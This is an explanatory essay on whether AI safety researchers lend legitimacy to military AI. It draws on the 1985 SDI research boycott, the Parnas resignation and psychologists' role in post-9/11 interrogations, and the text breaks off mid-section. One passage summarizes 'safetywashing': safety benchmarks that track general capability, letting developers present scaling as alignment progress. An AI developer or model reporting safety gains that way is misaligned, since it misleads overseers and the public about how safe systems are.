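# Do Safety Researchers Legitimize Military AI by Working on It?

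## The argument and its terms

Governments have paid for artificial intelligence research since the field began, and over the past decade the US military has become a large buyer of its products. The military now turns to some AI safety researchers, who are publicly respected for their work to make AI systems reliable, controllable or ethical. Critics object that, besides contributing technical skill, these researchers make military AI look respectable, and that a respectable program is easier to fund and harder to ban. Defenders usually reply that the military will build the systems with or without these researchers.

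Much of the dispute concerns autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025, defines these in its Directive 3000.09 as weapons that, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that finds a military installation and fires on it without anyone confirming the shot would qualify. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub 2026), explains that the directive does not ban such weapons. The directive requires senior officials to review a design before development and again before fielding, with an exemption for "urgent military need". In 2019 the department disclosed that no weapon had ever needed this review. Campaigners have sought a treaty banning autonomous weapons since the early 2010s.

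Most military AI is of another kind. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, searches drone and satellite footage for possible targets, and people decide whether to strike. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to prototype military uses of their general-purpose models, under agreements worth up to $800 million in total. Toh and Ayoub report that by February 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude to analyze intelligence and identify targets for strikes on Iran. These companies also employ safety researchers, some of whom had to take a position when the contracts became controversial in 2026.

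### The premises

In this debate, "engagement" means any cooperation with a defense institution, whether through funded research, advice, testing, or staying at a company that supplies it. The argument against engagement is a chain of five claims.

1. Safety researchers have a reputation for caution and integrity that defense programs lack.
2. When researchers engage with a program, some of that reputation passes to it.
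3. The borrowed credibility makes the program more acceptable to people whose consent or support it needs, such as legislators, recruits, the public or other states.
4. Greater acceptance leads to more weaponized AI, or lowers the chance of a ban.
5. This harm exceeds whatever good the researchers do from inside.

The argument needs four empirical claims to be true, about reputation, transfer, acceptance and consequences. If each has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since the effects come in degrees and a small shift in acceptance could matter a lot in a closely divided legislature. But they are a reason to check each step separately instead of judging the argument by how plausible it sounds.

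The comparison of harm and good is only partly empirical. It also requires a value judgment, such as how many civilian deaths a more reliable targeting system would have to avert to make up for a lower chance of a treaty, and a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The replaceability argument is about that guess. If others would take the researchers' place, perhaps with fewer scruples, then refusing prevents little harm and gives up the good. The argument seems to apply better to researchers' skills than to their reputations, because a program can hire another engineer more easily than it can find another well-known skeptic to approve of it.

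Even the claim about reputation is open to doubt. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had relatively little trust that the militaries of the countries where they worked would shape AI in the public interest. The American public, by contrast, had rated the US military as one of the most trustworthy actors. If most Americans already trust the military with AI, a safety researcher's reputation can add little to that trust, and the argument has to rest on the researcher's influence with narrower audiences.

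Recruits look like the most promising of these. In the same survey, 58 percent of researchers strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University, asked 160 AI professionals about working on Pentagon projects and found nearly 40 percent neutral and 38 percent positive. The two results are compatible if researchers object mostly to particular weapons and not to the Pentagon as a client. A respected colleague's example could plausibly sway the large neutral group, but neither survey tested that, and both predate the military's adoption of large language models.

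### Legitimacy, washing and normalization

Legitimizing a program means making it seem proper or acceptable to an audience whose consent or support it needs. Suchman (1995) gives the standard definition of legitimacy as a generalized perception that an organization's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some social system. Legitimacy therefore depends on the audience, so Congress can see a program as legitimate even if computer scientists don't. An audience can also grant a program legitimacy by mistake.

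Suchman distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a legislator supports a drone program because the factory is in their district. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what the organization does. An activity has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted and nobody thinks to ask for a justification. Safety researchers can lend mainly moral legitimacy.

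A small example is ASIMOV, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, to study how well autonomous weapons could keep to ethical standards. DARPA requested $5 million for it in 2024, with $22 million to follow in 2025. Award winners included the weapons makers RTX and Lockheed Martin. One philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that this was "kind of an Onion headline", referring to the satirical newspaper. But the magazine's reporter found that everyone interviewed was heartened that the military was at least considering ethical guidelines. The military had gained some moral approval for asking the question when work on the answer had barely started. This evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of people, several of whom had applied for the money.

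Ethics-washing is a way of seeking such approval without earning it. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, describes it in terms of purpose, as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, prefer an account based on behavior, in which an organization signals a commitment to ethics and then does not act accordingly. They prefer it because outsiders can observe conduct but usually not motives.

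Whether ethics-washing is judged by behavior or by purpose matters for defense cases. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted a set of Responsible AI Principles. The Defense Innovation Unit, its office for dealing with Silicon Valley, turned them into guidelines in 2021 and asked vendors to complete compliance worksheets. According to Toh and Ayoub, the unit's own review a year later found that contractors tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the department lacked the staff or tools to check. In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines from its website. This behavior looks a good deal like ethics-washing, but the purpose is much less clear, because an office that only wanted to appear responsible would have had little reason to document the failure.

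Neither definition requires bad faith from the researcher. Biddle and colleagues point out that a purely symbolic ethics office may consist of well-meaning people who give thoughtful advice. Their main example is the outside council that Google announced in March 2019 to help apply its AI principles. Its members were unpaid, were to meet four times a year, and could only make recommendations, which Google's engineers were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days, following criticism of its membership.

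The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had a similar experience on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where, by Green's account, 4 of the 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger was assigned to draft "red lines" that AI applications should not cross, and industry representatives had them removed. He later said that the industry was using ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for its investment strategy. So a researcher who truthfully says "I joined to make things better" may still not have answered the charge of legitimizing military AI.

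The charge of ethics-washing is also easy to overuse. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that the whole discourse of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. Some readers objected that this left out the scholars and activists who were using ethics to expose harm. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* criticizes the wider tendency to treat moral philosophy as only a communications strategy. Anyone who accuses an institution of ethics-washing has to identify a gap between what it signals and what it does, and the presence of an ethicist is not enough to establish one.

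Safety-washing is the same practice using safety research and safety claims, and it may now be the more relevant term. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found some form of the word "ethics" in 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. These counts show which vocabulary the company relies on for its public image, but not whether its conduct matched the language.

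Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the term more narrowly, for work that passes as safety research although it improves safety no more than it improves anything else. They computed how closely models' scores on safety tests track their general ability. One of these tests, MT-Bench, uses 80 conversational questions to measure how well a chatbot's answers suit human preferences, a common stand-in for alignment. Its scores had a 79 percent correlation with general capability, higher than the average correlation of about 68 percent among ordinary capability tests. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, report a higher score and call the result progress on alignment. Around half the safety benchmarks had this weakness. It was absent from tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where more capable models did worse on safety, so scale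 alone could not raise the score.

Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which the field treats a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. This credibility transfer happens among researchers, who could read the paper and judge for themselves. Legislators are less able to check, so they are probably no more resistant to it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) extends the concern to defense and warns of a race to the bottom in how agencies assess the risks of general-purpose models. It proposes holding those models to the established risk thresholds that other safety-critical and defense systems must meet, which a developer's reputation for safety does not help a model satisfy.

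Normalization is the process by which a contested activity comes to seem ordinary to a profession or the public. Its end point is what Suchman calls cognitive legitimacy. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. The company has since signed a deal with a maker of autonomous weapons, according to the introduction to an interview in AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. In 2025 one of its executives took a commission in the Army Reserve. These events show that the company's conduct changed quickly, but not whether its researchers came to see the work as ordinary.

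### Two neighboring objections

People often object to safety researchers doing military work for reasons other than legitimization. One common objection is that the work improves weapons, because a researcher who makes a target-recognition system less error-prone also makes it more useful to a commander. Another is that taking part in preparations for killing is wrong whatever its effects, so a researcher should refuse even if refusing changes nothing.

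Two hypothetical researchers show how these objections differ from the argument about reputation. The first does excellent work on a classified targeting system, and nobody outside the program ever learns of it. That researcher may have improved a weapon, and may have acted wrongly by taking part, but has not made the program more credible to the public. The second is famous and sits on a Pentagon advisory board that meets twice a year, but never influences a decision. The program can still publicize this researcher's involvement, even though it improved no weapon. The legitimization argument applies fully to the famous adviser and hardly at all to the secret engineer. Testing it therefore requires evidence of what audiences came to believe and do, rather than of how well the weapons perform.

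### Forms of engagement

Because the argument depends on an audience noticing, the forms of engagement differ a good deal in how much credibility they can transfer.

| Form | Example | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Seat on a public commission or advisory board | National Security Commission on AI | High; members' names appear on the recommendations |
| Military commission | Technology executives in the Army Reserve | High |
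| Openly funded research | ASIMOV, AI Forge | Moderate; mostly colleagues notice who took the money |
| Testing and evaluation | Checking a model before the military fields it | Usually low, unless someone publishes the results |
| Staying at a supplier | Safety staff at Google DeepMind | Low for each person, higher for a safety team the company advertises |
| Classified research | Secret work on targeting | Almost none |

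Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. More than 100 of its recommendations became law in 2021. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the members' standing and how much to a Congress that already wanted to act. Schmidt's standing came from business, as did that of the four executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab who became lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve in 2025. These executives are examples of highly visible engagement, but they are poor evidence about safety researchers.

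Openly funded research is probably the form most academics will encounter. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announces a joint effort with the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, to bring government, universities and industry together on AI problems that matter for national security but have no immediate commercial use. Voters may never hear of such a grant, but students and colleagues will see it in the acknowledgments of papers, so it is more relevant to recruitment and normalization than to public opinion.

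Work that outsiders cannot see may still reassure people inside a program, such as an officer who trusts a system more after learning who tested it. A researcher whose presence at a company went unnoticed can attract attention by leaving. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, opposed Google's Pentagon deal from inside the company, then resigned and explained the decision in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

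## Lending credibility: the 1985 boycott of missile-defense research

A researcher's good reputation helps a weapons program only if people draw conclusions about the program from the researcher's involvement. This can be reasonable, because people who can't judge a technical project themselves can often learn something from who is willing to join it. It becomes a problem when they overestimate how much they have learned.

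### Endorsement as evidence

Suppose a congressional aide gives a program a 50 percent chance of being sound, and believes that a certain expert endorses 90 percent of sound programs and 30 percent of unsound ones. Out of 100 sound programs and 100 unsound ones, the expert would endorse 90 sound programs and 30 unsound ones. Since 90 of the 120 endorsed programs are sound, an endorsement should raise the aide's estimate to 75 percent. Credibility transfer happens when an audience trusts a program more because a trusted person is attached to it, and in this case it is good inference.

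Suppose that the aide has misjudged the expert, who would endorse either kind of program 90 percent of the time. Then only 90 of 180 endorsed programs are sound, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent. The aide doesn't know this and raises it to 75 percent, which is 25 points too high.

An expert can be this undiscriminating without being dishonest. Some people join any program that has interesting problems or funds their laboratory. Others join because they expect a program to go better with a careful person inside. Someone with that motive might even be more likely to join a bad program than a good one, in which case the aide should lower their estimate of the program after learning that the expert has joined.

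The number of endorsers can mislead in the same way. Three discriminating experts who judged independently would justify an estimate of about 96 percent, but if all three joined for the same grant money, their agreement would provide almost no evidence.

An expert's refusal is also evidence about a program. The discriminating expert declines to endorse 10 of the sound programs and 70 of the unsound ones, so learning of a refusal should cut the aide's estimate that a program is sound to 12.5 percent. But the aide won't learn of a refusal when a scientist quietly never applies for a grant. A public boycott makes refusals visible, and the largest one in the history of American defense research took place in the mid-1980s.

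### The search for academic partners

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defensive shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a teaching case on research ethics, notes that such a shield would probably have had to intercept thousands of warheads without missing one. The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed "Star Wars". Most of the money went to industry. Congress's auditors, in GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), could classify $959 million of the program's contract spending for fiscal year 1985, of which businesses received 83 percent and universities 1.9 percent, or $18.6 million.

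SDI nevertheless had an office for attracting academics, the Office of Innovative Science and Technology, directed by James Ionson. According to GAO, part of the official justification for the office's program was to give academics a way into SDI research problems. In the spring of 1985 the office began an aggressive recruiting drive on campuses, which quickly drew roughly 3,000 inquiries. An office briefing document called the response "immediate and overwhelming".

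Paul Gray, the president of MIT, described the drive differently in a speech to graduating students that June. According to the transcript (MIT, 1985), he said the head of the SDI science office had told people that university participation would add "prestige and credibility" and would influence Congress to be more generous. Gray called this a "manipulative effort to garner implicit institutional endorsement" and said, "This university will not be so used." Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports that Ionson, the head of the office, made the remark at a meeting of university researchers in March.

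Ionson rejected this reading of the office's motives. In *SDI director says Soviets have shield*, an interview for the University of Michigan's student newspaper, Becker (1985) asked him about a similar quotation, that the office was "trying to sell something to Congress". Ionson replied that the aim had been to show Congress good ideas and was "by no means meant to garner political support for SDI". When he was about to leave the post, Charles asked him, for *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, whether the science program had been founded partly to win support on campuses. Ionson called this "absolute garbage".

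The most quoted evidence for the critics' case is therefore a remark known mainly through Gray's report. But other evidence supports the same case. In *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), scientists from government and industrial laboratories complained that recent administration statements gave the "erroneous impression" of nearly unanimous technical support. And Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told senators at a confirmation hearing that he had little interest in funding people who were outspoken against the department's aims, "even for basic research". Such a policy would exclude vocal doubters, making Pentagon-funded scientists look more united than scientists in general.

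SDI officials probably wanted academics to take part and saw political value in their participation. It is less certain how much of the recruiting that political value explains. The small sums going to universities suggest that the program did not depend on academics' labor, but basic research is often a small share of a young program, and officials may have hoped that it would produce useful results later.

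### Taking the money and disclaiming the endorsement

MIT continued to accept SDI projects. Its provost, Francis Low, explained in the student newspaper that professors were free to choose their research as long as the contracts did not restrict publication or access, and that accepting the work "in no way constitutes an institutional position". Gray based his speech on the same principle of institutional neutrality and used it to resist student demands that MIT sell its shares in companies doing business in South Africa.

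Gray and Low were in effect announcing that MIT would host SDI research whether or not SDI was sound, so neither the aide nor anyone else should infer anything about SDI from MIT's participation. If Congress had heard and believed them, the program would have lost its unearned credibility without any professor giving up a grant. Cornell tried something similar by requiring researchers who applied for SDI money to state in writing that sponsors could not use Cornell's name in publicity, according to Physics Today.

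The Cornell physicist David Mermin thought this was hopeless, because "no set of disclaimers can neutralize the implicit scientific endorsement" that each application would convey to Congress. He may well have been right, since a list of participating universities is easier to remember than the reservations that came with it, and an official defending a budget has good reason to mention only the list. But he was predicting how legislators would think, and neither side tested the prediction.

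### The pledge

Mermin's colleagues refused the money. The campaign began at Cornell in May 1985, led by David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, and joined with a similar effort at the University of Illinois. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

The text, which Thomsen reproduces in full, argues that a reliable defense of the population was technically infeasible, that a partial one would speed up the arms race, and that SDI money would bring secrecy to campuses. It also says that researchers who took part "would lend their institution's name to a program of dubious scientific validity" at a time when the program was seeking prestigious institutions to increase its support in Congress. This clause was aimed at people who opposed SDI but planned to take its money anyway, and it says they should recognize that "their participation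 would contribute to the political acceptance of SDI".

An earlier draft went further, claiming that political acceptance depended "crucially" on individual scientists. The organizers were wise to drop the word, since "contribute" is much easier to defend. The pledge also gave many reasons, so a signature doesn't show that the signer was persuaded by the one about legitimacy.

The pledge spread fast among physicists. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985. By May 1986, the organizers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Eight people in Berkeley's computer science division made a similar promise in Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985), *Statement on Star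 Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. An October 1986 newspaper report that accompanies that statement gave a national total of nearly 7,000 and said nearly 60 percent of faculty in 20 top physics departments had signed.

Engineers were less willing to join the boycott. The director of Cornell's electrical engineering department estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of its faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Their reluctance matters because someone who would never have applied for the money gives up nothing by promising to refuse it. *Interface with the Public*, a later ethics lesson from the American Physical Society, asks whether it is misleading for a graduate student on another agency's grant to forswear SDI funds. Such a signature still conveys an opinion, but a theorist's refusal denied the program only a name. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to SDI's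 chief, said that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic research anyway.

Scientists at industrial and government laboratories had a harder choice because they usually could not control where their funding came from. For some, taking the pledge might have meant promising to resign. Their open letter therefore asked Congress to limit the program without promising to refuse its money. One organizer, Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Labs, said the letter was meant to correct the claim by some SDI officials that opponents were outside the scientific mainstream.

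### What physicists and the public believed

A poll from the same period provides a check on whether participation indicated approval. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 randomly selected members of the American Physical Society. They considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent and opposed deploying it by 62 to 23 percent. But they favored basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent.

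So many physicists thought the shield was a bad idea but the research was acceptable. Anyone in Congress who took a physicist's SDI grant as a sign of support for SDI would have been making the same mistake as the aide. Charles reported, for example, that for J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, SDI was a way to pay for pioneering work on growing semiconductor crystals and had little to do with shooting down missiles. This supports the pledge's premise that participation would mislead people, and helps explain why many critics of SDI felt no obligation to stay away from its laboratories.

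The campaign had little visible effect on the general public. In January 1985, before the pledge existed, 62 percent of Americans in a CBS News/New York Times survey thought a Star Wars system could work and 23 percent did not. In November the figures were 58 and 27 percent. The small change was in the direction the boycotters wanted, but many others also criticized SDI that year. The Union of Concerned Scientists, for example, ran television commercials in the Washington area and a full-page newspaper advertisement signed by opponents of the program. The pledge was aimed mainly at Congress, however, and a national survey is weak evidence of what legislators thought of it.

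### The Parnas resignation

The most informative refusal came from inside the program. In May 1985 the SDI organization asked David Parnas, a computer scientist, to join an advisory panel on the software that would run the defense. Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the panel paid $1,000 a day. He had consulted for the Navy for years, had worked on software for military aircraft, and had no objection to defense research as such. He resigned on June 28 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called it the first known resignation by a scientist the SDI office had hired.

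The essays, published together as Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, deliberately avoid politics and focus mainly on whether software can be trusted. Engineers can usually trust a conventional machine after testing it at a limited number of settings, because small changes in input produce small changes in output. Software, however, can be in vastly more states than anyone can test, and a tiny difference between two of them can separate success from total failure. In practice, Parnas argued, large programs become dependable only because people use them under real conditions and fix what breaks.

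SDI could not follow that path. Its software would have to tell warheads from decoys that the defenders had never seen, while the enemy attacked its computer network. Nobody could stage a realistic test, and the war would end before programmers could correct anything. Parnas also doubted the proposed remedies. The mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs well under 500 lines long, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification to prove SDI's software against. The artificial intelligence of the day relied on rules of thumb that programmers added one at a time as old ones failed, and Parnas trusted it even less than ordinary code.

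The final essay, which bears most directly on endorsement, reports that several people told Parnas they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. It adds that every member of the panel stood to profit if the program went on. In an interview two years later, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) described scientists who knew that Reagan's version of SDI wasn't real and answered, "but it is good for my laboratory". Parnas does not name these colleagues, and he was arguing against the program. If his account is accurate, they closely match the expert who endorses sound and unsound programs alike.

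Such a resignation could count for more than a signature from a longtime critic. To change the earlier numbers slightly, an expert who is generally friendly to defense work might endorse 95 percent of sound programs and 60 percent of unsound ones. This expert's approval should raise the aide's confidence that a program is sound only from 50 to 61 percent, while a refusal should lower it to 11 percent. Parnas's record of military work made him more like this expert than most of the pledge's signers were.

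Other members of the panel disagreed with Parnas. Some told the Los Angeles Times that he had judged an undeveloped concept too hastily, and that the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. Their own report, the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), reached a favorable conclusion about the battle-management software. The members could have been right even though they stood to gain, but an outsider would have had to weigh the technical arguments to tell, which is what people rely on experts to do for them. Parnas was at least able to take his case to Congress. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that he told a congressional committee in December 1985 that the country could never be confident the software would work.

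### Objections from scientists

Some people who doubted SDI also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, expressed deep concern about the program's goals but urged scientists not to press colleagues about whose money to accept. Ruina argued that academics depend on one another's professional judgments, and that extending those judgments to "what cause is just" harms universities. Ionson similarly said that a few graduate students had written to him after others encouraged them to take their names off proposals, and called that a gross violation of academic freedom.

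The worry is reasonable, particularly for students, whose careers depend on the goodwill of senior faculty. But the pressure at Cornell seems to have been mild. Some activists there had wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but gave up the idea. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do the work. Hicks's statement to the Senate threatened academic freedom at least as much, since he was about to have influence over the money.

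Arno Penzias, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Bell Labs, had a different objection. He declined to sign the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement against SDI, although Robert Wilson, who had shared the prize, signed it. Penzias hadn't studied the program, and said that relying on his scientific credentials to judge it "would be dishonest".

The logic of the inference model also applies to the protesters. If a physicist would condemn any Reagan weapons program, his signature gives the public no more information than Parnas's colleagues gave by staying. The APS lesson applies too, since readers may take a signature for an expert opinion, and signers should know enough to justify one. The poll of physicists gives the boycotters a partial defense, because opposition was strongest among those who said they knew the most about SDI. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and even those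 who knew a lot about the program could still have had a prior view of it.

Supporters of SDI also included eminent scientists. A new group led by Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University had about 90 members by mid-1986, among them the physicist John Wheeler and a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. It told a Senate subcommittee that opposing SDI so early was "unscientific and unwise". Thousands had signed the pledge, but a group this small was enough for a senator looking for scientific cover.

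### Budgets after the boycott

If the pledge had deprived SDI of credibility it needed, Congress should have become less willing to fund it. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* records what presidents requested and what Congress appropriated. The final column is calculated from those figures.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billions) | Appropriated ($ billions) | Share of request |
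|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |

Congress settled the 1985 budget before the pledge existed, and it was already granting much less than the president wanted. Spending then doubled in a year and kept rising through 1990. Only the drop in the share of the president's request that Congress granted for 1987 and 1988 could be an effect of the boycott. If Congress had granted the same share for 1987 as for 1985, SDI would have received about $3.7 billion, half a billion more than it did. Assuming Congress would otherwise have kept to the 1985 share, that difference is roughly the most the boycott could have cost the program that year.

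The boycott probably deserves only a fraction of the credit for the cuts to SDI's budget requests. The requests had grown enormously, which made large cuts more likely. The Congressional Budget Office noted that SDI was taking a growing share of a roughly constant Pentagon research budget, so every increase took money from other projects that had their own defenders. In January 1987, Physics Today's *SDI* described a program losing momentum over what was affordable and possible. Technical doubts contributed to that, but they reached Congress by many routes, including testimony like Parnas's and advocacy by groups that did not ask anyone to refuse a grant. Budget totals offer no good way to separate the pledge's effect from that of the other criticism.

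University research shows even less sign of harm from the boycott. According to GAO, the science office's funding rose from $28 million in fiscal year 1985 to $111 million in 1986. Some of the increase was for small businesses and medical lasers, but the core science program roughly tripled, from $24 million to about $76 million. In June 1986 Physics Today observed that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed petitions. Ionson had told Becker of 2,700 to 3,000 proposals, each involving at least three people, so the office had plenty of other applicants.

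The boycott may have influenced scientists more than Congress. *Discursive Choices*, Rebecca Slayton's history of the movement, credits the boycotters with challenging the practices of military-academic research and describes how the campaign shaped scientists' identities. Members of the American Mathematical Society later adopted a resolution to "lend no support to the Star Wars program", according to *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* in The Scientist. They also agreed, by two to one, that military funding in general might injure mathematics in the United States.

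## Professional cover: psychologists and anthropologists in US military programs

The scientists who boycotted SDI worried that respected names on a list of grants would impress Congress. Professionals can also lend support inside the government, where few outsiders see it. An official who wants to do something legally risky can get professional cover by citing a professional's opinion, or even their presence in the room, as proof that the practice is safe, lawful or humane. The audience is mainly lawyers and other officials, so the professional has to be qualified but doesn't have to be famous.

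The best-documented American example is the work psychologists did in interrogations after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### Psychologists in the Justice Department memos

In 2002 the CIA asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether harsh methods it wanted to use on prisoners would break the federal law against torture. According to *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), the office advised that psychological harm amounted to torture only if it was significant and lasted "for months or even years", and that an interrogator who did not intend to cause severe mental pain was not committing torture. Interrogators could show that they lacked this intent by consulting experts, so a psychologist's reassurance was part of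 the legal defense.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002) shows how this worked for one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. The CIA proposed ten techniques, including slaps, stress positions, up to eleven days without sleep, and waterboarding, which produces the sensation of drowning. Nine of the ten came from SERE, a course that trains American military personnel to survive capture and resist interrogation. The lawyers approved the proposed techniques, relying on facts from the CIA, many of which came from psychologists.

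Some of these facts were about people in general. Of 26,829 students who took the Air Force's version of the course between 1992 and 2001, only 0.14 percent, or about 37 people, had left it for psychological reasons. The CIA's on-site psychologists, who knew the waterboard from Navy training, had seen no significant long-term harm from it. Other facts were meant to show that this record applied to Zubaydah, whose psychological assessment had found no existing condition that made lasting harm likely. A medical expert with SERE experience would also be present throughout to stop the procedures if necessary, in case the record and the assessment had missed something.

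The evidence was weak. The trainees were American service members who had consented and knew the course would end. The Air Force did not survey them afterward, so the 0.14 percent includes only people who dropped out during training. The CIA had found no published data on the effects of any technique except sleep deprivation. The psychologists' confidence substituted for the missing evidence, and the psychologists were hardly independent. Under the plan, a SERE psychologist who had worked on the interrogations from the start would be one of only two people in contact with Zubaydah.

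Similarly, in 2003 some people inside the CIA objected that it was unethical for James Mitchell, a contract psychologist, to take part in interrogations. Mel Gravitz, a prominent psychologist who had long worked with the agency, wrote an opinion that the profession's ethics code should be interpreted "flexibly", with weight given to protecting the nation. Hoffman and colleagues' sources told them that this opinion allowed Mitchell to continue. The public did not know about the opinion, so its usefulness did not depend on public reputation.

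It is harder to say whether the CIA's program would have stopped without psychologists. The lawyers wrote that their advice might not apply if the facts changed, so removing the psychologists would at least have reopened the legal question. But the office had approved the techniques orally a week earlier, and a determined agency could probably have found another expert. This kind of cover takes very few people. The American Psychological Association had more than 120,000 members by 2015, and the CIA could still have had the handful it used even if nearly all of them had refused to help.

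### The 2005 task force

Getting a whole profession to rule that military work is ethical is much harder than replacing an individual psychologist. In November 2004 The New York Times reported on a leaked Red Cross document alleging that psychologists at Guantánamo Bay, the US detention center in Cuba, had been involved in coercion "tantamount to torture". The American Psychological Association responded by creating a task force on ethics and national security.

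The association chose the task force's nine voting members from 111 nominees. About 70 percent of the nominees came from outside the military and government, but six of the nine members worked for the Defense Department, one of them as a contractor. Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, had recommended five of the six in a letter to the association. Her husband, Russ Newman, ran the association's most influential department and took part in the task force's meeting.

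The task force met over one weekend in June 2005. It concluded that psychologists could ethically advise interrogators as long as they had no part in torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and tried to keep methods "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". The Bush administration was defining torture so narrowly that this prohibition did little to settle which methods were allowed. The task force did not say whether psychologists could recommend sleep deprivation or stress positions.

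The association hired Hoffman and colleagues in 2014 to investigate, and they concluded that its ethics director, Stephen Behnke, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the rules loose. Behnke's main partner was Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist and task force member. An early draft by Behnke would have barred psychologists from recommending techniques that caused psychological distress, with a large exception for preventing violence. Banks replaced this with a handwritten request that psychologists be "mindful" that a detainee might be innocent or know nothing useful.

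Even the formula about safe and legal methods came from the military, so the Pentagon was in effect asking the association to approve the Pentagon's own standard. Banks had put the formula in a draft Army policy. The Guantanamo Bay Detention Hospital's *Detention Medical Interface with Behavioral Science Consultation Team* (2005), a procedure that took effect four months before the task force met, used the same words to describe the psychologists' mission.

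The military evidently valued the association's approval. Hoffman and colleagues write that Banks wanted its "good housekeeping" seal. He told Behnke that the Army's surgeon general would soon face the Senate and that the association's support would "mean a lot". A staff member reported that an assistant to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld would be waiting by the fax machine for the document. The association's board declared an emergency and adopted the guidelines within a week. In 2013 the Pentagon's policy on interrogation consultants still included the full report.

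Three voting members had no ties to the Defense Department. Their experience is the most relevant here to someone who joins a military advisory body hoping to improve it. Michael Wessells, an expert on protecting children in war, was one of the three. He argued for using the Geneva Conventions to define what psychologists could not do, but the military members replied that they could not publicly contradict US law. Wessells then pressed for limits on specific techniques and lost again. All three accepted the final report, partly because Behnke promised that a casebook with detailed examples would follow within months.

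No casebook appeared, and Wessells resigned after about half a year. The association's leaders cited the three outsiders' approval as proof that the report was more than a pro-military document. The outsiders later acknowledged that a firm refusal might have made a difference. They influenced the discussion but got none of the limits they wanted, and their names made the report look more balanced than it was.

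### Were the psychologists there to protect detainees?

Banks and Behnke had a serious argument for keeping psychologists involved. People with complete control over others tend to become harsher over time, a process known as behavioral drift. Someone trained in human behavior might notice this and intervene. Military SERE schools use psychologists in this way because even instructors who are pretending to be captors can go too far.

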